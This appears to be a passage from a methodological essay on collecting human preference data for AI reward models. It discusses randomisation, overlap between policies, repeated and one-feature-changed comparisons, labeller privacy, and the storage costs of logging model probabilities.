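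Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population the gold standard. Assigning policies to prompts at random prevents strong models from receiving mostly easy prompts. Assigning response pairs to labellers at random ensures that who judges a pair does not depend on its text. Randomising which response appears on the left ensures that neither response benefits from its position on average. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) randomised the positions of an AI-written answer and a human-written one, and did not tell its 100 annotators which was which. However, the annotators also had to say, on the same page, which answer looked more human, and this question could have influenced their preferences.

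Choosing models at random does not remove confounding if users judge answers to their own prompts, as in the example of medical experts and lay users. We could use the votes to compare two models fairly for the people who asked the questions, but not to learn whether lay users like jargon.

The person who asked a question usually knows best whether the answer helped, and random allocation of prompts loses that knowledge. A collector could keep the users' own votes and also send a random tenth of the pairs to other people. With 1,000 extra labels, the standard error of an overall preference rate would be at most 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a difference of five points. Such a difference could come from different tastes or from the outsiders not knowing what the user wanted, so it would call for further investigation rather than an automatic correction.

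Later data processing must also preserve the randomisation. UltraFeedback's random choice of models is a good start, but pairing responses by rating lets the judge's errors affect which pairs are selected. Filtering by how long users spent can cause a similar problem, because the responses affect that time. Even then, randomisation cannot create behaviour that the models never produce. UltraFeedback's models came from several families and ability levels, yet their scores for truthfulness and instruction-following were strongly correlated.

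### Designs that keep overlap

A complete record is of little use if the dataset lacks the comparisons needed to separate a response's quality from its generator's style. In the Olmo 3 preference data, the source of every response is known, but the source also determines the label. The collector would have needed pairs of responses from the same model, labelled by someone who judged them.

Collectors should therefore plan to include same-policy pairs. These are especially useful when they come from models of different ability, since a weak model's mistakes may differ from a strong model's. Collectors also need some pairs across policies, because same-policy pairs alone may leave some behaviours with no chain of comparisons linking them. A common opponent, like the human-written summaries in OpenAI's dataset, can connect many policies without every possible pairing.

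Overlap within each group of people takes more data than overlap in the whole sample. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses HUMAINE, a dataset of 174,000 votes on 33 models that includes voters' age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers kept only 15 models so that each group would have enough connected comparisons. Even then, one ethnic group had 1,392 votes. Fifteen models make 105 possible pairs, so that group averages about 13 votes per pair.

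A collector can use active selection and still preserve overlap by choosing some comparisons at random. Suppose an algorithm selects 90% of the pairs and the other 10% are drawn uniformly at random from the candidate pairs. Every candidate is then at least a tenth as likely to be selected as it would be under entirely random selection, so weighting the data to represent all candidates equally never requires a weight above 10. The random 10% also provides a test set that the algorithm did not select.

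One purpose of repeated comparisons is to detect changes over time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* included comparisons between its supervised baseline and human-written summaries in most batches. The share of workers' choices favoring each stayed roughly constant, which suggested that their standards had not changed much. This check could still miss a change that affected only other kinds of summaries.

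Repeats can also distinguish indifference from disagreement, but only if some people answer more than once. Suppose a pair gets an even split. Everyone might be choosing at random, or half the people might firmly prefer each response. Asking more people would give another even split either way. If the same people answered again, their answers would match half the time if they were choosing at random and every time if they had firm preferences. People may remember their earlier answers, so a collector could use closely related pairs or wait before repeating one.

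### Changing one feature at a time

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that collectors should go beyond random samples of ordinary model output and make targeted interventions. For a given prompt, a collector would generate two responses that differ in only one feature, such as length or tone. By balancing these pairs across groups of users, the collector would learn whether different people react differently to that feature.

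Such pairs support a simple summary of a feature's effect. For a feature that is either present or absent, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the *average marginal component effect* as

$$\text{AMCE}_k = \int \mathbb{E}\big[L(Z_k=1,\, Z'_k=0,\, Z_{-k}=Z'_{-k}=z)\big]\, m(z)\, dz.$$

$Z_k$ and $Z'_k$ indicate whether each response has feature $k$, and $z$ describes the features that both responses share. The expectation is the chance that the response with the feature wins. The analyst chooses $m(z)$, the weight given to each $z$. If a formal tone wins 70% of comparisons for work-related prompts and 30% for casual ones, its average effect is 50% when the two kinds of prompt are weighted equally and 62% when work-related prompts get 80% of the weight. The result still depends on the mix of prompts, but the analyst chooses that mix openly instead of inheriting it from unknown policies.

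In the summarisation project, this kind of data revealed that the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was biased towards longer summaries. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and the model preferred the edited versions 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. The bias was not visible in this overall figure, but when the improvement made a summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

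Changing only one feature of an answer is difficult. Removing 100 words may also remove an important fact, and a more formal tone may make the writer seem more knowledgeable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their proposal depends on better control over generated text. Collectors can reduce the problem by having people other than the labelers check which features changed. They should also report the edits that failed this check, since easy edits may not represent the difficult ones.

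### Costs and partial measures

Labeller privacy is probably the strongest reason not to publish a full record. A permanent code for each labeller links everything that person wrote, and 50 linked prompts could reveal their job, town and illness even if each prompt reveals little by itself. Adding age, ethnicity and political affiliation makes identification easier. LMArena's session IDs are a useful compromise because they link votes within one conversation without linking a person's separate visits. A publisher can also replace exact ages with broad ranges and keep sensitive details in a restricted archive. *compar:IA* uses automated privacy filters, but a collector should count what such filters remove, because they may remove some topics more often than others.

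Companies may not want to reveal which models they compared or how they trained them. Replacing policy names with codes preserves much of their value, because an analyst can still find pairs where both responses came from the same policy, check which policies were compared with each other, and fit the data from each policy separately. The code must change whenever the model, system prompt or sampling settings change. Codes don't provide response probabilities, so an analyst can't use them alone to reweight the data for a new policy.

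Barla and colleagues note that outside collectors often can't obtain those probabilities from proprietary models. A company that doesn't want to publish them could calculate a weighted estimate itself and release only the result. Outsiders would have to trust the calculation, but they would learn more from it than from a model's name.

Storage is a weaker objection. UltraFeedback has 255,864 responses with an average length of 305 tokens, or about 78 million tokens. Saving a four-byte log-probability for each token would take about 312 megabytes. Saving one for every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary at every step would take about 16 terabytes, but the weighting methods described earlier need only the log-probabilities of the tokens the model chose. Video, search results and complete computer states can take much more space. A collector who can't keep them for every comparison could keep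 them for a random sample.

A reward model that receives policy names as input may also learn to favour the policy that usually wins instead of judging the response. The names should therefore be in a separate file that analysts use for sampling, weighting and testing. Even without the names, a reward model can often recognise the generator from the text. Developers can use the names to test for this on pairs from the same policy, where a model that only recognises generators would be right about half the time.
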